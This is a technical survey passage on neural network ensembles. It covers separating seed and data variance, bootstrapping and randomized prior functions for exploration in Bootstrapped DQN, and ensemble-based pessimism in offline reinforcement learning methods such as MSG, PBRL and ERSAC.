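Jiménez and colleagues also found that the seed caused more variance than the data for most inputs, in two experiments that used fresh data sets instead of resamples. In the first, they generated 20 data sets from a noisy curve and trained with ten seeds on each. In the second, they divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each to predict how long a trip would take. Each taxi network was trained on only about 1% of the trips, so the balance could differ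 for a network trained on all of them.

Together, these studies show that the ratio of data variance to seed variance depends on the size of the data set, the noise and the network, so anyone who needs both variances has to measure them.

An ordinary ensemble may not recover the combined variance from the data and the seed. On the noisy curve with 100 training points, Jiménez and colleagues measured an average total variance of 0.041, but the estimate was 0.007 from a deep ensemble and 0.006 from a bootstrapped ensemble. With 500 points, the total was 0.013 and the estimates were 0.004 and 0.003. The omission of data variance can't easily explain the whole shortfall. If seeds account for more than half of the 0.041, the deep ensemble also missed much of the seed variance. The test of the bootstrap was imperfect too, because each member's resample contained only 60% of the training data.

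### Cheaper estimates

A full grid of fifty resamples with five seeds each requires training 250 networks, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the variation from the data and the variation from the seed from fewer networks.

Sluijterman and colleagues call their method Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles. It works as follows:

1. Train five networks on all the data with different seeds, and save a checkpoint of each after 70% of its training. Each network predicts both a mean and a noise variance.
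2. For each network, generate new targets by adding noise of the predicted size to its own predictions.
3. Return to the checkpoint and repeat the last 30% of the training on the new targets.
4. Use the variance between the five original networks as the seed variance. Use the average squared difference between each original and its retrained version as the data variance.

Starting from a late checkpoint keeps the retrained network near the same minimum, so the difference should come from the new targets rather than the seed. The procedure takes only 30% more training than a deep ensemble. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original networks still make the predictions. In the same tests, an ordinary bootstrapped ensemble often had prediction errors about 20% larger.

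The sum of the two estimates was within 5% of the true total on three of four simulated data sets and about 20% too high on the fourth. Sluijterman and colleagues also built 80% confidence intervals and measured their coverage at each test input. On the concrete data, coverage was typically about 16 percentage points away from 80%, compared with 29 for a deep ensemble and 57 for an ordinary bootstrap. The intervals still failed at inputs where all members made the same large error, because neither kind of variance includes shared error.

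Huang and colleagues remove the seed noise instead of measuring it. They train one network on the real data, then train a second from the same starting weights on the same inputs, but with every label set to zero. In theory, a very wide network's final output is the sum of a term determined by the labels and a term left over from its random start. The second network's output contains only the term from the random start, so subtracting it from the first network's output gives the average output over infinitely many seeds.

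One such pair trained on the full data and another trained on a resample are enough for a confidence interval, so the calculation needs only four networks. But an interval based on a single resample is very wide. If the corrected estimates are 5.0 from the full data and 5.2 from the resample, the 95% interval is 5.0 plus or minus 12.7 times their difference, or roughly 2.5 to 7.5. More resamples make the multiplier much smaller.

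In simulations with up to 1,024 training points, the 95% intervals contained the true value in at least 95% of trials in all sixteen main settings. The corrected network was also more accurate than the average of five ordinary ones. These conditions were favourable, since the targets had almost no noise and most of the error that averaging could remove came from the seed. The theory guarantees the subtraction only for extremely wide networks trained on all the data at each step, not for ordinary networks trained on small random batches. The simulated networks had 32 units per hidden layer for every training point. At that ratio, a network for CIFAR-10 would need 1.6 million units per layer.

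### Whether to resample when training deep networks

Measuring data variance requires some change in the data, but many ensembles are built only to improve predictions. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) tested whether resampling the training data helps them do so. They built ensembles of four or five image networks that differed in their starting weights, their resampled data, or both. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

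| Data set and network | One network | Different starts | Different resamples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Ensembles whose networks had different random initializations and trained on the full data did best every time. In the last row, the ensemble whose networks differed only in their bootstrap resample did worse than a single network.

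A resample omits some images and repeats others, and either could lower accuracy. To find out which did, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 images with no repeats, about the number of distinct images in a resample. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with resampling, so the missing images were the main cause. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the same explanation for their poor results with bagging. They still considered resampling useful for models whose training always ends at the same solution, since those models have no other source of variety.

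Dirichlet weights keep every example, but they still lower accuracy. In Jain and Bates's experiments, single networks trained with these weights were 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 83% for networks trained on the unweighted data. On ImageNet the figures were 51% and 55%. Unequal weights waste information, so a weighted average of n observations is about as precise as a simple average of n/(1 + k₀) observations, where k₀ is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. Dirichlet and multinomial weights both have a k₀ of 1, so each member has about the precision of half the data.

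*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) argues that tests of accuracy on one input at a time can hide what resampling adds. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and so does a coin with the same face on both sides if that face is equally likely to be heads or tails. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. An agent that learns from its first toss needs to distinguish the two cases. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore score joint predictions, which give probabilities for several outcomes together.

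They compared results with and without resampling in ensembles that already had prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to the members to make them differ. For linear regression, they proved that resampling matters when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. Without resampling, all the variation between members comes from the prior functions, and the variance shrinks with the square of the amount of evidence when it should shrink only in proportion to it. If one direction in the input space has ten times as much evidence as another, its variance should be a tenth as large, but without resampling it is a hundredth. Rescaling the prior functions can correct the variance in one direction but not both.

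Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. On unmodified CIFAR-10 data, resampling didn't improve on well-tuned prior functions, and masks that kept only half the images for each member made the predictions worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues then gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, so that some classes were noisier than others. With this data, masks that kept 75% or 90% of the images clearly improved the joint predictions. The 90% masks also improved predictions for single images, but the spread between members trained with them would understate the data variance unless it was rescaled.

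Resampling also helped in a small simulated decision problem, in which agents repeatedly chose among four actions whose rewards were noisy to different degrees. Of the three agents compared, the one that used both prior functions and resampling lost the least reward while learning which action was best. The one that used neither did far worse than the other two.

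## Training an ensemble of value functions: Bootstrapped DQN and random prior functions

In the image and text experiments, the data set was fixed before training began. A reinforcement learning agent usually collects its data as it learns, and its current value estimates determine what it collects. If it wrongly gives an action a low value, it may never take that action again and so never correct the error. Training several value functions can help, because the agent can use their disagreement to find and try actions whose values are still uncertain.

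DQN, the Atari system, explores more crudely, using a rule called ε-greedy. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but takes a random action with a small probability ε. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single Q-function with an ensemble and had the agent follow one member at a time.

### How Bootstrapped DQN works

Ten separate networks would need far more computation than one, so the members of a Bootstrapped DQN share most of their layers. The screen image passes through a common trunk, which then splits into K heads. Each head outputs its own Q-values and counts as one ensemble member. The algorithm runs as follows:

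1. At the start of an episode, pick one of the K heads at random.
2. At every step of that episode, take the action with the highest Q-value according to that head.
3. Store each transition in a replay buffer, a memory of recent experience, together with a mask of K zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 with probability p.
4. Every few steps, draw a batch of stored transitions and update each head on the ones its mask allows.

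In the experiments, one mask covered a whole episode. As with resampling whole episodes, this keeps dependent steps together.

Each head also has its own target network. For head k, the target is

y = r + γ Q_old,k(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_k(s′, a).

The current head chooses the next action and the target network supplies its value. This rule, called Double DQN, reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

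Picking a head at random approximates Thompson sampling, which takes each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. If seven of ten heads give going left the highest value at the start, the agent will begin about 70% of its episodes by going left. As more heads give the same action the highest value, the agent explores less.

### Why the agent follows one head for a whole episode

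Suppose a row of cells has a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts near the left. It soon finds the small reward, and under ε-greedy it then mostly moves left. To find the large reward, it would need a long run of random moves to the right. If each move were decided by a fair coin toss, it would move right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

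An ensemble can find the large reward much sooner. Suppose the agent has been as far as cell 7 but has never moved right from there, and one head happens to give that move a value of 2. With γ = 0.99, this head's target for moving right is 1.98 in cell 6 and about 1.96 in cell 5. TD learning carries the high estimate back to the start. When the agent next picks this head, it walks to cell 7 and tries the new move. If it finds no reward, training lowers the estimate. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent takes several unrewarding steps to reach a place where it can learn something.

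This works if some head overestimates the untried move at the edge of the explored region and the agent follows that head long enough to get there. No head needs to have learned the way to the reward. If the agent picked a new head at every step, it might move right under one and back left under the next. A majority vote would fail too, because nine heads that favour left would always outvote one that favours right.

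Osband and colleagues tested all these rules on chains of N cells, with episodes of N + 9 steps. They state that any method without deep exploration has an expected learning time of at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes, which is 611 for 20 cells and more than 500 million for 40. In runs of 2,000 episodes, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. The same ensemble failed when the agent switched heads at every step or followed the majority vote of the heads, so a good set of value estimates alone was not enough.

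The result depended somewhat on the encoding of the agent's position. With a simpler encoding, two of ten runs failed to find the best policy within 2,000 episodes.

### The Atari results

Osband and colleagues trained Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN with ε-greedy exploration, and it took less than 20% longer to run. On Breakout, learning was faster with more heads, but a small number provided most of the gain.

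The ensemble sped up learning more than it improved the final result. In the published table of best scores, Bootstrapped DQN scores higher than a single Double DQN agent on 24 games, lower on 24 and the same on one. Many Atari games give small rewards along the way to larger ones, so exploring with random moves already works fairly well.

Games with rare rewards remained hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key, Bootstrapped DQN reached the key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But Bootstrapped DQN didn't learn properly from its success, and its best score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human.

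Gradients from all ten heads add up in the shared trunk, which in effect raises its learning rate. Dividing these gradients by ten gave better final scores but slower early learning. On 14 games, an index of the reward collected early in training averaged 0.35 for DQN, 0.41 for Bootstrapped DQN with the division and 0.62 without it. Some of the difference in learning speed therefore came from the size of the trunk's updates.

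It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from exploration. The test scores were based on a majority vote of the ten heads, which can improve play even if the agent explores no better. The agent still took some random actions during training.

### Why the masks made little difference

Despite its name, Bootstrapped DQN didn't use the bootstrap in the Atari runs. Osband and colleagues tried several values of p and found that all performed about equally well and better than DQN. They chose p = 1, which trains every head on every transition, because smaller values waste part of each batch. The system is therefore a deep ensemble with a shared trunk.

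They called the result strange, since resampling had been essential for useful uncertainty estimates in their small regression problem. They suggested several reasons why the heads still differed:

- The heads start from different random weights, so they can generalize differently even when they agree on the data.
- Each head has its own targets. Two heads that see the same transition can receive different training signals, and small initial differences can grow.
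- The Atari games were deterministic. The same action in the same state always had the same result, so there was no noise for resampling to reveal.
- The agent collects many frames before its policy changes much. Even with p = 0.5, the heads might see nearly identical data.

These are explanations after the fact, and the experiments didn't distinguish between them. But the explanations suggest the result may not hold in noisy environments, where another sample of data could give noticeably different values.

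With p = 1, as in any deep ensemble, disagreement among the heads doesn't measure data variance. It can still be useful for exploration, which only requires the heads to differ in the right places.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

Differences in initial weights are an unreliable source of uncertainty in an ensemble, and resampling the data can't always make up for this. If an agent has taken a thousand steps without receiving a reward, every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards. Every member can then fit its data by predicting zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. If they all do, their predictions are identical and give the agent no reason to explore.

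*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the problem using a regression on eleven points. The target is zero at ten of them and positive at the rightmost. The members of a deep ensemble fit the points with almost no disagreement anywhere. The members of a bootstrapped ensemble disagree far to the right, because some resamples leave out the positive point. But far to the left, where the nearby targets are all zero, they agree almost perfectly, even though there are no data there.

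Their remedy is to give each member a prior function. The member's output is the sum of this fixed random network and a trainable one:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a).

Here f_k is the trainable network and p_k is the prior function. To build the ensemble, the method repeats these steps for each member:

1. Give f_k random starting weights, and draw a separate random network p_k.
2. Resample the data or add random noise to the targets.
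3. Train f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits the altered data, leaving p_k fixed.

If p_k gives 3 where the data show a value of 0, training pushes f_k towards −3 there. At an unvisited state, p_k might give 2 and f_k might give −1, for a total of 1. Another member has a different prior function, so it will probably give a different total. The members therefore agree where there are data and differ elsewhere.

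For TD learning, both the prediction and the target must include the prior function. The target is r + γ times the highest value of f_old,k + p_k in the next state. A high value at an unvisited state can then spread back to earlier states, as it did in the chain. The rest of the algorithm is Bootstrapped DQN with p = 0.5.

### Exact Bayesian inference in the linear case

Bayesian inference combines a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, with the data to give a posterior. Osband and colleagues justify the method for linear models with Gaussian noise by proving that each trained member is an exact random draw from the posterior.

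The five returns from the start, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, show how this works. Suppose each return has a known noise variance of 6, and the prior for the state's value has mean 0 and variance 6. To make one member, draw a random value z from the prior, add fresh noise of variance 6 to each return, and compute

(sum of the five noisy returns + z) / 6.

The prior draw counts as one more observation because its variance equals that of the noise. Over many members, the estimates average 25/6, or about 4.2, and their variance is (5 × 6 + 6)/36 = 1. Bayes' rule gives the same mean and the same variance, 1/(5/6 + 1/6) = 1.

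Both sources of randomness are necessary. If z were always 0, the variance would be 30/36, or 0.83. If the returns had no added noise, it would be 6/36, or 0.17. With no returns, the members would be draws from the prior, with a variance of 6, whereas the ordinary bootstrap would have nothing to resample.

For a general linear model with weights θ, noise variance σ² and prior variance λ, the trainable part minimizes

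Σ (noisy target − prediction of the sum)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ‖².

The last term penalizes large trainable weights and keeps each member near its own prior function. Osband and colleagues also describe a version that has no second network and instead pulls the weights towards random starting values. The two versions are equivalent in linear models but not in neural networks, and neither has a proof for neural networks.

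### Tests of prior functions

The main test was a harder version of the chain. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and moves left or right as it falls one row at each step. It has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies from cell to cell, so it can't succeed by repeating one action. Each move right carries a small penalty. Only an agent that moves right every time gets the reward of 1, and any other policy earns zero or less in total.

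Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 members on grids of up to 60 rows. All the ensembles did much better than ε-greedy, but only those with prior functions solved the large grids. Their learning time grew roughly as N³, where N is the number of rows, rather than as 2ᴺ. For 60 rows, N³ is 216,000 and 2ᴺ is about a billion billion. Pulling the weights towards random starting values gave little or no benefit over a plain bootstrapped ensemble. One likely reason is that random changes to thousands of weights affect the output unpredictably, while a prior function changes it directly.

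In the second test, a cart had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The agent receives a penalty for every movement and a reward only while the pole is upright and the cart is centred, so at first it does better by not moving. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task. DQN, the ensemble without prior functions, and D4PG (then a leading method for continuous control) never earned a positive reward. Performance in Montezuma's Revenge also depended strongly on the prior functions.

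The size of the prior functions' outputs needs tuning. On the pole task, the agent settled for standing still when the outputs were too small, and took much longer to unlearn them when they were too large. Osband and colleagues left open which kinds of prior function suit a given problem, a question researchers have tried to answer with later designs. These tasks were chosen to be nearly impossible without deliberate exploration, so the gains are likely to be smaller where rewards are frequent.

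Prior functions also help outside reinforcement learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues added them to ensembles of 100 image classifiers trained on 10 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The priors hardly changed predictions for single images but clearly improved joint predictions for several images. The advantage was smaller with ten networks, so a small ensemble may not show the full benefit.

### How the spread matches the standard uncertainty bonus

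An older way to direct exploration is to calculate a bonus for each action, with a large bonus when the agent has little relevant data. In linear problems, the spread of a suitable ensemble estimates this bonus.

Suppose Q(s, a) is a weighted sum of known features, written wᵀφ(s, a), where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. The data contain n transitions with features φ₁ to φₙ and targets y₁ to yₙ. Define

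Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

This matrix records how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. Least squares gives the weights ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ. If each target has independent noise with variance 1, the covariance of ŵ is Λ⁻¹ΛΛ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹. The variance of the fitted Q-value is therefore φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, and its standard deviation is

b(s, a) = √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ).

This is the standard bonus. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) derive it this way in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, and *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a similar derivation. If the members of an ensemble fit the same transitions, each with fresh noise in the targets, the ensemble's standard deviation will be close to b.

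In a lookup table, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the bonus b is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits. It is 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. With shared features, the bonus can also be computed for actions the agent has never taken. If the data contain four transitions with only the first feature and one with only the second, an untried action with both features gets a bonus of √(1/4 + 1), or about 1.1.

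An exploring agent adds a multiple of b to its value estimates, while an agent learning from a fixed log subtracts it to get a lower confidence bound. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) uses the same link to show that, in linear problems, a suitable penalty of this kind keeps the estimates from being too high with a chosen probability.

The derivation behind this link treats noise as the only uncertainty in the targets, but in TD learning the targets also contain uncertain value estimates. The derivation also requires the members to train on different data, because linear models that differ only in their seed make the same predictions. It therefore doesn't explain why the Atari ensemble worked with p = 1, when every member trains on the same data.

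When the data contain nothing about some feature, Λ has no inverse, so the bonus formula fails. The usual fix is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to Λ, which is equivalent to assuming a prior. An ensemble reproduces the bonus computed with this modified Λ if its members also have random prior functions, by the same result that made the five-return example exact.

Ensemble spread can be useful even without the linear assumptions. Ye and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards or transitions in logs from simulated robots, then trained ten Q-networks on the logs, giving less weight to transitions on which the networks' estimates differed more. The average return across twelve combinations of robot and corruption was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for a similar method without the weights.

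### The cost of learning from other members' data

When ten members take turns acting, each collects only about a tenth of the data it learns from. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) that this can make individual members perform worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of experience.

They trained ten-member Bootstrapped DQN ensembles on 55 Atari games, without a shared trunk or masks, and compared them with a single Double DQN agent. In most games, the members playing alone scored lower than the single agent. The same happened on three of four simulated robot tasks, where they used ensembles of soft actor-critic (SAC) agents, each with its own policy network. On Humanoid, a walking robot, the average member scored roughly 3,000 points less than a single agent when the replay buffer held 200,000 steps.

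Lin and colleagues combined the members by majority vote for Atari and by averaging their actions for the robots, which recovered much of the loss and sometimes all of it. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members were worse than that agent. Most of the ensemble's advantage in those games therefore came from voting, which casts doubt on exploration as the main reason for Bootstrapped DQN's Atari results. Wider exploration may still have helped, but the members' poorer learning could have hidden the benefit.

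To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same batches of data. One agent played 90% of the episodes and the other played 10%. The second agent did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between the ensemble members and a single agent. Since both agents had the same data, the difference must come from how little of it the second agent had produced. An agent that overestimates an action will usually try it and discover the error, but an agent that learns mainly from others' play gets fewer chances to correct its own mistakes.

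Several obvious remedies failed or had costs of their own:

- A larger replay buffer helped on two of the robot tasks but not consistently on Atari.
- Drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes didn't close the gap, and neither did switching members at every step.
- Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members but made them more alike, so voting gained less.
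- Masks that kept 75% of the data for each member lowered performance in the games tested, perhaps because they left each member with less data.

The original Bootstrapped DQN shares its trunk, so its heads probably suffer less from this problem than fully separate networks do.

Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy called Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, or CERL. Each member keeps its own network but gets extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' Q-values. With ten members, each network has one main output and nine extra ones, and only the main output is used to choose actions. Training the extra outputs forces the network's internal representation to carry information about the other members' policies, which may help it learn from their data.

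On Humanoid, CERL reduced the gap from about 3,000 points to about 500. CERL adds at most 5% to the number of parameters in the Atari networks. CERL ensembles that voted or averaged their actions had the best overall results on both Atari and the robot tasks. The method still needs separate networks to keep the members different, which takes a lot of computing resources when the networks are large.

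Similar trade-offs appear in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function. *SAPG* (2024) trains a leader policy on its own data and on data from several follower policies. On two tasks with simulated robot hands, the leader did significantly worse with all the followers' data than with a random subset the same size as its own data. The followers' data are noisier for the leader and can outweigh what it learns from its own experience.

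*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes the problem mathematically. The leader reweights the followers' data by importance sampling, and as the policies move apart, a few transitions get most of the weight. For example, four transitions with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 carry about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted ones. The paper argues for limiting how far the followers drift from the leader, so that they still explore different actions but produce data the leader can use.

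## How uncertainty passes through the value targets

In ordinary regression, the targets come from the data, so the length of a taxi trip doesn't depend on the network that learns to predict it. But a TD target contains another value estimate, which may be wrong. How much ensemble members disagree therefore depends on which value estimates go into their targets.

In the three-cell corridor, suppose three members value the last cell at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and γ is 0.9. If each member uses its own estimate, their targets for the middle cell are 0.72, 0.90 and 1.08, so they disagree about that cell too. If they all use the average, each gets a target of 0.90, and they agree on the middle cell even though its value is as uncertain as before.

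A third option is to subtract the standard deviation, 0.16, from the average before computing the shared target. Every member then gets 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.75. The members agree again, but the uncertainty now lowers the estimate.

These choices matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and can't try an action to check its value. A policy that picks the highest-valued actions tends to pick overestimated ones. Many offline methods therefore use an ensemble to compute a lower confidence bound on each action's value.

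### Independent and shared targets

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared two ways of computing this bound for a policy π. With independent targets, member i learns only from its own estimates:

yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

With shared pessimistic targets, every member learns from the same number:

y = r + γ [ mean of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′)) ],

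where the mean and standard deviation run over all members j. After training, both designs report the ensemble mean minus the standard deviation. Shared targets were the more common choice in the work they reviewed, often with the lowest estimate in place of the mean minus the standard deviation.

In the corridor, both designs give the middle cell a bound of about 0.75. The designs can differ when the value at one state affects a network's estimates at others. Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed this using the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training has an exact formula. A matrix C describes how the network generalizes, with each entry giving the change in the fitted value at one next state when the target of one logged transition rises by 1.

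Some entries can be negative. For example, a straight line through targets y₁ at position 1 and y₂ at position 2 has the value 2y₁ − y₂ at position 0. Lowering y₂ by 3 raises the value at position 0 by 3, so a penalty at one position can increase the value at another.

Let δᵢ be the error that member i's random starting weights leave at the next states after one round of regression. Repeated rounds of TD learning multiply the effects of rewards and errors by

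M = I + γC + γ²C² + …,

where I is the identity matrix. If R lists the logged rewards, the bounds at the next states approach

independent targets: MCR − standard deviation of (Mδᵢ)

shared targets: MCR − M × (standard deviation of δᵢ).

The first term, MCR, is the value estimate without any pessimism, and the designs differ only in the penalty. With independent targets, the penalty is the spread of the members' errors after propagation, whereas with shared targets it is the spread after one regression, which is then propagated. Propagating the spread means multiplying a standard deviation by M, which can give a negative number and turn the penalty into a bonus.

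Suppose the members' starting errors have standard deviations of 1 at state A and 4 at state B. Raising B's value by 1 lowers A's by 0.5, and there are no other effects. With shared targets, the penalty at A is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the supposed lower bound is 1 above the unpenalized estimate. With independent targets and uncorrelated errors, the penalty is √(1² + (0.5 × 4)²), or about 2.2.

If the effect of B on A were +0.5 instead, the independent penalty would still be 2.2, but the shared penalty would be 3. Shared targets can therefore also be too pessimistic, because they add standard deviations as if errors at different states never cancelled.

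The theorem guarantees only that independent targets give a bound no higher than the ensemble's mean. That bound may still exceed the true value if the members share an error. The members also differ only in their starting weights, so the theorem does not cover data variance.

To check that the bonus can occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of linear models on small random data sets, each with five episodes of five steps, and excluded any in which the values might diverge. In 221 runs, the shared design gave an optimistic bound for at least one state and action. The rewards and states were pure noise, so this figure doesn't indicate how often the problem arises in real tasks.

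In another test, an agent moved steadily right along a line with a gap in the middle of the data. With independent targets, the spread was small to the right of the gap, grew across it towards the left, and was large but roughly constant beyond it, as one would want. Shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound here, so the flaw doesn't appear in every task.

### Results with separate networks

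Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline algorithm on independent targets, called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). It alternates between two steps:

1. Update each Q-network towards its own target, using its own target network.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The multiple was 4 or 8 in most experiments. Such a bound would almost never fail for a normal distribution, but the multiple here is tuned and does not correspond to a confidence level. MSG can also add a term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those in the log. This helps when the log contains only expert behaviour, because an ensemble trained without bad actions has little basis for estimating their values.

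On standard tests with simulated running and hopping robots, MSG roughly matched the best earlier methods. Its advantage was much larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze. The logged runs follow arbitrary paths, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, so it must combine pieces of different runs. The table compares MSG with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the log, and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the previous leader on these tasks. Scores are roughly the percentage of successful runs.

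| Maze and data set | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The MSG scores come from the best settings found for each task, and the CQL and IQL scores are the published ones. CQL scored slightly higher than MSG on one of the two easiest mazes.

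A more direct test changed only the targets. With shared targets, ensembles of either 4 or 64 networks failed completely on the medium and large mazes. On the other robot tasks, four networks with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network. With four networks, a shared minimum target worked as well as MSG, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 data sets.

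These results strongly favour independent targets, but they don't show that false bonuses caused the failures. Excessive penalties could also have caused them, especially in a large maze, where the reward has to pass back through many steps. The sharp drop with 64 networks would fit that explanation, since the minimum of 64 estimates is usually lower than the minimum of four.

Separate networks are expensive. With 64 of them, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs from supervised learning:

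- **Multi-head networks** share every layer except the last, much like Bootstrapped DQN. With 64 heads, training ran at 88% of the single-network speed.
- **Multi-input multi-output networks** pass several copies of the input through one network, which returns a separate prediction for each.
- **Batch ensembles** share their main weights, but each member rescales them with its own small set of numbers.

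All three were competitive on the simpler robot tasks, where batch ensembles did best, but they failed on AntMaze with most settings. One likely reason is that members with shared weights also share errors, even when each has its own target. Shared errors matter less for exploration than for a lower confidence bound, which depends on how much the members disagree.

### A common penalty on separate targets

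PBRL, the algorithm in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combines the two designs. Each of its ten members uses its own value estimate, but all subtract the same penalty:

yₖ = r + γ [ Qₖ(s′, a′) − β × standard deviation of Q(s′, a′) ].

Subtracting the same number from every target lowers their mean but leaves their differences unchanged. Disagreement between members can therefore propagate back to earlier states, as it does with independent targets. The penalty still passes through the regression, so in principle it could raise values elsewhere, but β was only 0.01 in the main robot experiments.

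Most of PBRL's pessimism comes from extra training on actions that may be missing from the log. For each logged state, the algorithm draws ten actions from the current policy. Because the log may not contain the outcomes of these actions, each member's target is its own current estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation across members. The multiple starts at 5 and falls to 0.2 as the estimates improve. If three members value such an action at 8, 10 and 12, their standard deviation is about 1.6. With a multiple of 1, their new targets are about 6.4, 8.4 and 10.4.

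A simpler rule would set all these targets to zero. In the PBRL experiments, this also lowered the values of logged actions, because the same network represents both. Training without extra actions also worked poorly, as did general remedies such as penalizing large weights. Two extra actions per state were enough for a clear improvement.

The theory behind PBRL applies to linear problems, in which the extra actions act like a Bayesian prior. It assumes that these actions cover every direction of the feature space and that their targets equal the true reward plus the expected value of the next state. The algorithm has no access to those targets, so it substitutes its own penalized estimates, and the guarantee doesn't apply when it uses them.

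PBRL averaged 74.4 across 15 robot data sets, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for a method that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour. Adding prior functions raised the average to 76.7. Training took about 1.7 times as long as with CQL. These tests didn't include AntMaze, so they don't show how PBRL performs on the tasks where independent targets mattered most.

### Worst cases over several actions

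SAC-N, a widely used offline method, takes the lowest of its N members' estimates for each action and uses it in a shared target. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ignores how the members' errors on different actions are related.

Suppose one ensemble member assigns two actions values of 10 and 2, and another assigns them 2 and 10. For a policy that picks each action half the time, both members give an average value of 6. SAC-N takes the minimum across members for each action separately, so it gets an average of 2 instead of 6.

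Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC) defines a set of plausible value vectors, with one number per action, and uses the worst one for the current policy. The minimum in SAC-N corresponds to a box-shaped set that allows any combination of the individual estimates. A tighter set contains only weighted averages of the ensemble members' vectors and gives the correct answer of 6 in the example.

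The version they mainly use is an ellipsoid around the members' mean vector μ. If the vector π lists the policy's action probabilities and Σ is the covariance matrix of the members' values, the worst-case value is

πᵀμ − ρ√(πᵀΣπ).

This is a lower confidence bound on the policy's average value, with ρ chosen so that the ellipsoid covers, for example, 90% of the members. It allows errors on different actions to cancel.

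All ensemble members still learn from one target, and Chenreddy and Delage point out that the basic training loss does not stop the members from fitting it identically. If they did, the set would shrink to a point and the pessimism would disappear. Early stopping, a prior or some other constraint is needed to prevent this.

One version replaces the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network with a small extra part that takes a random vector as input. Different random vectors produce different value estimates, and a fixed prior network keeps these estimates from converging where data are scarce. If the output depends linearly on the random vector, the mean and covariance have exact formulas, so sampling is unnecessary. This assumes the uncertainty is normally distributed.

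ERSAC helped most when data were scarce. The table gives scores on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, relative to 100 for a reference policy.

| Logged transitions | SAC-N | Ellipsoid from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an Epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 |

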